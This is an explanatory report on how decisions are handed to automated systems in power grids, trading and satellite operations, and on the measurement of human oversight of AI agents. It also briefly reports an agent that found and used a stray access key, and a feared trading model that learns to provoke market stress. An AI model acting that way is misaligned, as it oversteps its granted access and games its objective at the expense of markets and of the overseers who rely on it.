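Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in Hz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is generation minus demand, so it is negative when a power station fails. S is the total capacity of the spinning generators on the grid. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which those generators could supply their full capacity from their rotational energy alone. The 2 is there because that energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

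Take a 50 Hz grid with S = 30 GW and H = 4 seconds that loses 3 GW of generation:

df/dt = 50 × (−3) / (2 × 4 × 30) = −0.625 Hz per second

If nothing responds, the frequency falls to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Continental European grids start disconnecting customers automatically at that frequency. With half the inertia, the fall would take 0.8 seconds.

In practice, several kinds of equipment respond, in roughly this order.

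| Time after the loss | What responds | What people set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Spinning generators release energy as they slow down | Which generators run that day |
| Within about a tenth of a second | Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment | The current and voltage that trip each relay |
| Under a second to half a minute | Batteries and power-station governors change their output | How strongly each one reacts to frequency |
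| Whenever frequency falls too low | Other relays disconnect blocks of customers | The frequency thresholds and the order of the blocks |
| Every few seconds, for several minutes | Automatic generation control adjusts power stations | The targets and the stations that take part |
| Several minutes | Operators bring in replacement power | Reserves and emergency procedures |

A protective relay measures conditions on a line or machine and opens a circuit breaker if they are outside its set limits. Automatic generation control is slower and centralized. A computer compares the power flowing across its area's borders with the schedule, corrects for any error in frequency, and sends power stations new output levels. Operators can watch and override this process, but relays open breakers without their involvement.

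In August 2019, a frequency drop in Great Britain led to the disconnection of more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The automatic disconnections kept the rest of the country supplied. Engineers had set the order of disconnection long before, so nobody chose which customers to cut off that afternoon.

### The Iberian blackout

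On 28 April 2025, automatic disconnection failed to prevent a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in some regions, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the grid operators' association, describes the event as the first of its kind. The blackout began with excessive voltage, and frequency collapsed only at the end.

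Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Adding reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines produce a lot of reactive power, so a grid needs equipment that can absorb it on mild, sunny days.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung twice across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with an agreed procedure that included reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. With less power spread over more lines, the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the swings.

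The voltage on Spain's grid started climbing again at 12:32 p.m., just after large solar and wind plants had cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57 a fault-protection device near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed within about two seconds. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were starting to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and two seconds later their alternating-current links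 to France and Morocco had disconnected.

At 12:32 Spain was using only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In this case, the panel recommends replacing the manual step with automatic control.

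The relays that disconnect customers worked as designed in both countries, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage. More inertia wouldn't have prevented the blackout either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step even when inertia was much higher, so the frequency equation above would have given little warning of this blackout.

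Limits that people had chosen years earlier left little or no margin between the highest voltage Spain's grid allowed and the voltage at which its power plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had protection set even lower than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, with no delay to let the voltage fall. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

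The parties disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, blamed power stations that had not absorbed reactive power as the rules required, and said its own equipment worked correctly. The panel, which had no mandate to assign liability, found that several conventional power stations fell short, but Spanish rules set no explicit standard for how quickly they should react and no financial penalty for failing. After the final report, Red Eléctrica insisted that it "did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026).

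UKERC rejects some commentators' claim that renewable energy was to blame, because solar and wind plants can control voltage and Spain hadn't required them to. The grid operator had noticed the gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

People took most of a day to restore a power supply that had collapsed in about 90 seconds. Most power stations need electricity from outside to start, so engineers had to begin with the few that don't, build small local grids around them and join those together. Several of these attempts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some power stations and local network companies also lost their phone connections. Portugal's grid was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

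### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' machines can also disrupt a grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, because many faults are brief, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

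NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains in its *Incident Review* that the data centres' backup systems can cover a brief dip with batteries and then return to the grid. Many also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to their own generators until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once. The total reached about 1,500 MW, at 60 data centres by DatacenterDynamics' count, and most of it didn't return for hours.

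Each rule was sensible by itself, because reconnecting a line usually restores it quickly, and moving a data centre to its own generators protects the computers from an unreliable supply. The failure came from the way the rules interacted, as it did with the two AWS programs that deleted an address record. The grid's planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for such a large loss of demand. Frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 Hz, and operators switched off equipment that was raising the voltage.

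A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, and from Dominion, the local utility. A badly tightened connection had overheated, and a power line came loose. The relays again cleared the fault properly, and automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, and a little over a minute later another 1,099 MW of demand disconnected in response. PJM puts the overall loss at roughly 3,800 MW, or almost 4% of the power its customers were using.

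PJM's surplus of generation pushed its area control error, which automatic generation control is meant to keep near zero, from −246 MW to +3,928 MW in a minute. Frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz because PJM belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America. Operators told power stations to produce less, and PJM was back within its limits in nine minutes; the standards allow 30. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. Some years ago, grid operators had the same trouble with solar and wind plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances.

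### What AI does on the grid

The relays and backup systems in these events followed fixed rules. In 2026, AI mostly does work that is less directly involved in operating switches. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank equipment for maintenance. A manager can override a ranking and send the crew elsewhere, but the software that chooses which power stations to run may use a demand forecast without anyone checking the figure for each hour. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is moving to AI forecasts with Google's help, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

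PJM also uses a Google tool called HyperQ to check applications from companies that want to connect new power plants. For example, it looks for proof that the developer controls the site, and it flags possible gaps for staff. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists other tasks where AI could help, such as scheduling repairs, training operators and judging when a transformer is wearing out. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, rules out "autonomous operation of the grid" and says the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

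Newer projects have similar aims. The US Energy Department is paying for AI tools that would support operators in real time and speed up studies of new connections (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning, also for connection studies (Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026). These studies can take months, so people have time to check the machine learning results against a conventional simulation.

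One obstacle to giving AI more direct control is that companies can't always audit it. An expert told Wilden that few utilities could later trace an AI system's inputs, its actions or the reasons for those actions. Engineers can test a relay across the whole range of currents and voltages it is likely to encounter, and after a blackout they can compare its records with its settings. Both checks would be harder with a neural network that switched power lines on and off. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a growing dependency on it, though the rules for such systems are still developing.

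### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs can react to a price in millionths of a second, and firms compete to be first, so a program that waited for a person's approval would miss most of its trades. People choose the program's strategy and how much it may risk. Two well-known failures show what can happen when hand-written rules leave something out.

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down 4% fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described how this happened in a joint report that September. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

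High-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts and, because they try not to hold much for long, quickly sold them again, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. All this trading added little real demand, but it caused the selling program to sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

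At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, leaving few offers, some of which were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from pre-crash prices. They did not cancel trades closer to those prices, such as sales at 40% below them.

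In the flash crash of May 2010, the US share market lost close to $1 trillion in value, by a common estimate, but regained most of it within the hour. The cause is still in dispute. In 2015 US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2011) that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse.

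The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was simpler and cost the company much more. Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, Knight had prepared new software for a change at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new software, the marker switched that function on again.

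That function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, and nobody had tested the old function afterwards. The function therefore could not detect that an order was complete and kept sending out smaller orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight received 212 customer orders, made 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million.

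People at Knight had some chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too and made the losses worse. Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

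### Trading halts and pre-trade limits

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, and regulators revised them after 2010. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Individual shares have tighter limits, which for large companies are generally 5% above or below the average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

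A trading halt gives people time to discuss a problem that only machines could otherwise react to, but a badly chosen limit can add to a panic. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. Investors who saw the market approaching a limit had good reason to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

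Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to US markets to check automatically that each order looks reasonable and doesn't exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight was the first company the SEC penalised under this rule, with a fine of $12 million. European rules also require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

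An error at Citigroup in London shows why it matters where a firm sets such limits. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares in May 2022 but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The trader received warnings but could dismiss them without reading them all. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

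Official bodies treat AI trading mainly as a growing risk. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas a typical actively managed share fund took more than a year. It said AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile under stress, and suggested that exchanges review their rules for halting trading. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, warned the following month that firms using similar models and data might all buy or sell at once.

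In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure covers uses ranging from fraud checks to customer service, so it isn't a good measure of autonomy in trading. In April 2025 the Bank raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. A limit on the size of each order wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because every order could be small.

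### How Starlink avoids collisions

Two satellites can approach each other at more than ten kilometres a second, too fast to dodge at the last moment. An operator has to predict where both will be and move one of them hours earlier. So operators share ephemerides, which list their satellites' predicted positions, along with estimates of how wrong these could be. Every eight hours, a US military squadron compares the ephemerides with its catalogue of tracked objects and warns of close approaches.

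The uncertainty matters as much as the distance. A predicted miss of 500 metres is safe if the error is likely to be 20 metres, but not if it could easily be 500. Software combines the two into a probability of collision. SpaceX (2026) says in its latest half-yearly filing with the US communications regulator that its satellites move if this probability is above 3 in 10 million, compared with the usual industry threshold of 1 in 10,000. The company also applies some criteria based on distance alone. It has described the system as autonomous since at least 2022, so people set the threshold and the software plans the individual manoeuvres.

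| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The latest total works out to one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. If a person took half an hour to review each one, SpaceX would need about 70 people a day working eight-hour shifts, not counting reviews of close approaches that turn out to need no action. Unlike a grid operator, SpaceX could in principle have people review each decision, but the number of decisions would make this very expensive.

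The table may make space look more dangerous than it is. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, an article on Space.com, notes that the total number of maneuvers for the latest 12 months is more than three times that for 2024. But SpaceX launched many more satellites over this period, and it also lowered the collision probability at which they maneuver, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. In 2022 this threshold was 1 in 100,000, more than 30 times higher than it is now. Much of the increase could therefore come from risks that were once too low to trigger a maneuver.

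A low threshold makes more sense for a large fleet than for a single satellite. Suppose a fleet has 200,000 close approaches in six months, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision. Each chance is below the usual industry threshold, so no satellite moves, but the expected number of collisions is about ten. If each chance were 3 in 10 million, the expected number would be 0.06. The drawback of a low threshold is that satellites move more often, and each move uses fuel and makes the satellite's future position harder for others to predict.

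Coordination is harder, because two satellites that both move could end up on a collision course again. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after the estimated collision risk rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said a fault in its alert system had kept its staff from seeing the latest messages. Now SpaceX usually takes responsibility for moving. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two operators often divide the work by time so that they don't have to talk each time. The visiting satellite can change course well in advance, and Starlink moves if a risk remains closer to the encounter. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months.

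These arrangements rely on accurate information about the other satellite. SpaceX complains that some operators publish no predictions, announce manoeuvres too late or leave no contact details, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share nothing. Some of the predictions it receives are physically implausible, such as a path that would take a satellite in a stable orbit back into the atmosphere. Others have uncertainty estimates that are too low, which is more dangerous because the software may calculate a low risk and take no action. SpaceX has a commercial interest in making rivals look careless, and few of them publish comparable figures, so it is hard to check how common these problems are.

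New satellites are particularly hard to avoid because the US military can take from a day to several weeks after a launch to catalogue them and screen them for collisions. A satellite will not avoid an object missing from its data, however cautious its threshold. SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that in December 2025 a newly launched satellite from China passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that the operators had not coordinated beforehand.

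### Who sets the limits

People have more control over these systems than their speed suggests, because engineers can spend months choosing a limit that a machine will apply in milliseconds. But each owner tends to choose limits that protect its own equipment. For example, a data centre may disconnect from the grid after three voltage dips to protect its computers. If nearby data centres use similar settings, thousands of megawatts of demand might disconnect at once. Only someone who knows all the settings can foresee this, and the grid's operators in Virginia didn't know them in 2024.

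Small failures can reveal such settings before a large one does. The Iberian panel wants grid operators to investigate whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly, even on an ordinary day, and to check that the generator's protection matches what the grid needs. After the 2024 event, NERC similarly advised grid companies to get models of how large customers respond to faults and to consider those responses when setting up automatic reconnection.

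Changing the limits can take years. In July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to write its first binding standards for data centres. NERC and PJM both sent the regulator proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). NERC's first standards were not due to cover which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate. NERC expected to add that in 2027. PJM (2026) wants to move sooner, by requiring data centres of 50 MW or more to stay connected through ordinary disturbances from 16 January 2027. Existing data centres would have until January 2028 to comply, three and a half years after the 2024 event. PJM already serves 10 GW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 GW more by 2030.

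## How the handover of decisions is recorded

Nobody counts how many decisions people have handed to machines overall, so researchers have to work from company surveys, usage logs, government registers and collections of reported accidents. These sources give counts of firms, software sessions, projects and news stories, so researchers have to be careful when using them to draw conclusions about decisions.

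### Surveys of financial firms

Some of the best survey data come from British finance. Its regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019 and published the latest edition on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The table shows what firms let their agents do.

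| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and the 2% in the last row represents about two firms. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

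An agent in the second row might carry out thousands of actions a day without anyone looking at them, as long as each one is within the rules, so people don't necessarily approve nearly everything the agents do. Older automation is probably missing from the figures too. A trading program that follows hand-written rules isn't usually called an AI agent, so a bank could send most of its orders automatically and still be among the other 98%.

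The result also depends on what a survey means by autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the regulators' strictest category. The two surveys reached different firms, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the definitions.

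The 2% in the regulators' 2024 survey was a share of AI uses, while the 2% in 2026 was a share of firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same. The 2024 survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, drew on 118 firms and found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions.

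The share of AI uses that are fully autonomous can also be very different from the share of decisions made without human review. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems. One blocks suspicious card payments without human review and makes a million decisions a day. The other 49 each make 100 recommendations a day for staff to consider. The fully autonomous system is 2% of the bank's AI systems but produces 99.5% of their output.

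Firms may not know enough about their own systems to answer surveys accurately. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. In 2026, 94% had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. A firm that doesn't monitor its agents has little basis for estimating how often they act alone.

### Usage logs

Logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most detailed public study, covers millions of interactions with agents built on the company's Claude models. Anthropic can follow a session with Claude Code, its own coding agent, from start to finish. But for agents built by customers, it sees only individual actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and can't reliably link them into sessions.

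Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest stretches grew quickly. In late September 2025, one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that figure had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. These times don't show whether the user was watching the agent while it worked.

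Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each step and start watching for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop.

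That is plausible, but the group of users changes over time. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study didn't measure whether the interruptions prevented any harm. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has a commercial interest in the question, argues from these results that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action.

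Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 actions, mostly by customers' agents. Claude judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. It judged that 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which makes the 73% too high. But customers may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also can't always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, and although some of the work was close to infrastructure, such as installing bug fixes on live websites, the study provides little evidence about ports or power grids.

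Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, mainly to see whether people without coding experience could direct the agent. Cloud companies and grid operators also keep detailed logs of their own systems, but the public usually sees parts of these logs only after something has gone wrong.

### Government registers

Some governments publish lists of the AI they use. In the United States, civilian federal agencies must report their AI uses every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's file, counts 1,040 uses in full operation and 440 pilots. Most of the rest were still in development or had ended.

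Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) instead counts 1,818 uses as deployed or in pilots. The two counts differ by 338, which is the number of entries that AI Analytics doesn't place at any stage. Including unclear entries can therefore raise the count of working systems by almost a quarter.

The growth figures also depend on what agencies list and which 2024 count is used as the baseline. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in its use of AI, because NASA had begun listing research and development projects that it used to leave out. That change accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. Global Government Forum puts the growth at 105% because it compares the 2025 total with an early count of 1,757 for 2024. FedScoop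 also reported that OMB's 2024 list later grew to 2,133. Measured from that count, the growth is 69%.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research. It also lets agencies report common commercial uses, including generating code and managing cybersecurity controls, as a group without describing each one. An agency whose AI writes most of its software patches could disclose this in a single line, even though a bad patch can stop a whole service.

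Agencies have to provide more detail about "high-impact" uses of AI, but a use qualifies only if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. The previous rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. If an official accepts a program's ranking of cases 99 times out of 100, the agency could still say that the official's judgement is the principal basis. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 32 uses had lost their higher-risk label since 2024, more than half of them because the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

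AI Analytics reports that agencies had established a "human failsafe" for only 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and gave no answer for 317. Some of the 317 may not have needed an answer, because OMB requires one only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and the 445 include others. Brookings looked at the deployed uses and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information about risk. The 37 may include systems whose fail-safe is an automatic cut-off rather than a human, because OMB asks only whether the system has "an appropriate fail-safe."

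OMB's form does not cover how many decisions a system makes or what share take effect before anyone reviews them. The answers agencies do give have also needed correction. GAO reviewed 23 agencies' earlier inventories and told 15 agencies to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

The United Kingdom's register covers fewer projects but a wider range of technology, including complex statistical models as well as AI. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect, or that deals directly with the public, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. On the standard form, departments can describe how often they use a tool and how people review its output. This is closer to a record of delegation than the American form, but departments answer in their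 own words, so their answers are hard to total.

An OECD article published in April 2026 counted 125 British records. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* reports 136 by August, from 73 public bodies. The American total is much larger, partly because it includes internal tools, retired systems and unfinished projects.

The British register also has known gaps. Police forces don't have to submit records, and DSIT's *Response*, the science and technology department's reply to an information request, lists only two that they have submitted. The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* reports that the register is still missing many high-risk systems that British campaign groups have identified.

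Even a complete government register would leave out most of the automated systems that run infrastructure. Private companies own many of the ports, power lines and data centres, and nearly all the trading programs, and they don't have to list their systems in either register.

### Collections of reported incidents

Another approach is to collect failures. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a published report of harm or near-harm involving AI, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The database defines AI broadly enough to include the 2010 flash crash and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which the software followed hand-written rules.

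The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on automation. Its software searches news worldwide, picks out articles about harm from AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor also records hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. The software covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but it can split one event into several or count a general warning about AI as an incident.

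Both collections depend mostly on the press, so their totals combine three quantities:

reported incidents = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the press

Suppose that in one year the use of AI agents triples, their failure rate halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report a failure. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), although each use is half as likely to fail. If journalists lose interest the next year, reported incidents can fall while actual failures increase.

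Some failures are also more newsworthy than others. An agent that deletes a season of a television show will probably make the news, while a program that orders slightly too much food for months probably won't. When an automatic weather station misses freezing drizzle, there may be no sign that anything went wrong. Companies have little reason to publicise a failure that customers haven't noticed.

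Incident collections are much better at showing how systems fail than how often they do. The reports on PocketOS showed that an agent might find and use a stray access key, and other companies could check for the same weakness without knowing how common it was.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Companies can count overrides, the human decisions that replace or stop a machine's decision. A low override rate can mean that the system works well or that people have stopped checking its decisions.

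Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and people override 1% of them, or 100. If the system errs in 5% of cases, it makes 500 errors. Even if every override is correct, people catch only 100 of the 500, or a fifth. If the system errs in just 1% of cases, the same 100 overrides could catch every error. They could also catch none, if people overrode 100 correct decisions and left all the wrong ones alone. In general:

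share of errors caught = override rate × share of overrides that were right ÷ system's error rate

The override rate is the easiest of these numbers to collect. To estimate the others, a company has to check some of the decisions that people accepted. Suppose 60 of the 100 overrides were right, and a random sample of 500 of the 9,900 accepted decisions contains 20 errors, or 4%. That suggests people missed about 396 errors and caught 60, or about 13% of the total.

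This method requires a way to find out the right answer. Hurricane forecasters can compare a model's predicted track, and their own changes to it, with where the storm went. SpaceX has a harder task, because once a satellite has moved, nobody can observe whether it would have been hit.

Anthropic's interruption rate, like an override rate, is ambiguous because users interrupt for different reasons. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as users supplying missing context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help to continue alone. A rise in interruptions could therefore mean better supervision, a worse agent or impatient users.

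When people take no part in a system's decisions, they may never override it, no matter how often it is wrong. The Japan Meteorological Agency had never retracted a public earthquake warning before October 2026, even though it issued a false one in July 2020.

### Records that would show delegation directly

The share of decisions that take effect without human review would be a much better measure of the handover than the number of AI systems a company owns. To calculate it, a company needs a count of all decisions and a strict definition of review. If an employee approves 500 decisions in an hour, each gets about seven seconds, which may be enough to check a parcel's address but not to judge a change to a power grid. The company should therefore also publish the typical review time and separate minor decisions from those that could cause serious harm.

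The published figures that come closest to measuring this handover are incomplete. SpaceX reports how many avoidance manoeuvres its satellites make but not the share that people review. Anthropic estimates how many agent actions involve a person, though only for its own models. The companies that answered Senator Markey's questions about driverless vehicles wouldn't disclose how often remote staff help.

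A second useful record is the time available to intervene, from when a person could first learn of a decision until it is too late to prevent its effect. This matters most when compared with the time people need. If operators have two minutes to stop a bad command but usually take ten to diagnose one, their presence offers little protection.

Japan's weather agency publishes a monthly table of the seconds between detecting an earthquake and issuing each public warning, which is the most time anyone could have had to stop that warning. Elsewhere, such timings tend to appear after a failure, as in the detailed timelines published by AWS and the expert panel on the Iberian blackout.

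The date and result of the last fallback test would show whether people can still do the work without the machine. A useful entry might read, "On 3 March, staff ran the warehouse by hand for four hours and shipped 30% of the usual orders." A written emergency plan is weaker evidence, because the people who knew the manual method may have since left.

Public results of such tests are rare. Japan's internal affairs ministry announces drills of its warning relay and the number of local governments taking part, but the drills test the automated relay itself. European rules require power stations that can restart a dead grid to test this ability at least every three years, though the results normally go to the grid operator. One reason to keep some results secret is that a list of power stations that failed would help an attacker choose a target. The operator could still publish test dates and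 the share of tests that succeeded without naming the stations.

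## Why organisations delegate decisions and whether the effects add up

Records can show that a company has stopped checking its software's decisions, but not whether stopping was sensible. That depends on what the checks cost, what errors they prevented and who would have been harmed by those errors. A choice that makes sense for the company can still be bad for everyone else. Some writers argue that many such choices, each reasonable on its own, are together reducing people's influence over society.

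### When human review pays

Suppose a haulage company's software assigns loads to trucks, and an employee could check each assignment before it takes effect. Review pays for itself when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the software makes an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of a review, including any delay. If p is 1%, d is 50% and L is $1,000, each review prevents an average loss of $5 (0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000). If a review costs $8, the company saves an average of $3 per decision by dropping the review.

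But the haulier may not bear the whole loss from an error. A missing load can stop a customer's factory and delay other companies' deliveries. If each error costs $10,000 in total, of which the haulier pays $1,000, a review prevents an average loss of $50 and should stay. The haulier still has a reason to drop it, because it receives only $5 of that benefit. Over a million decisions a year, dropping review saves the haulier a net $3 million and costs everyone else $45 million.

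Review becomes worthwhile for the haulier once its own loss from an error exceeds c ÷ (p × d), or $1,600, so it wouldn't have to bear the full $10,000. Better software can also make dropping review the right choice for everyone. If p falls to 0.1%, a review that costs $8 prevents an average loss of only $5, even when L is $10,000.

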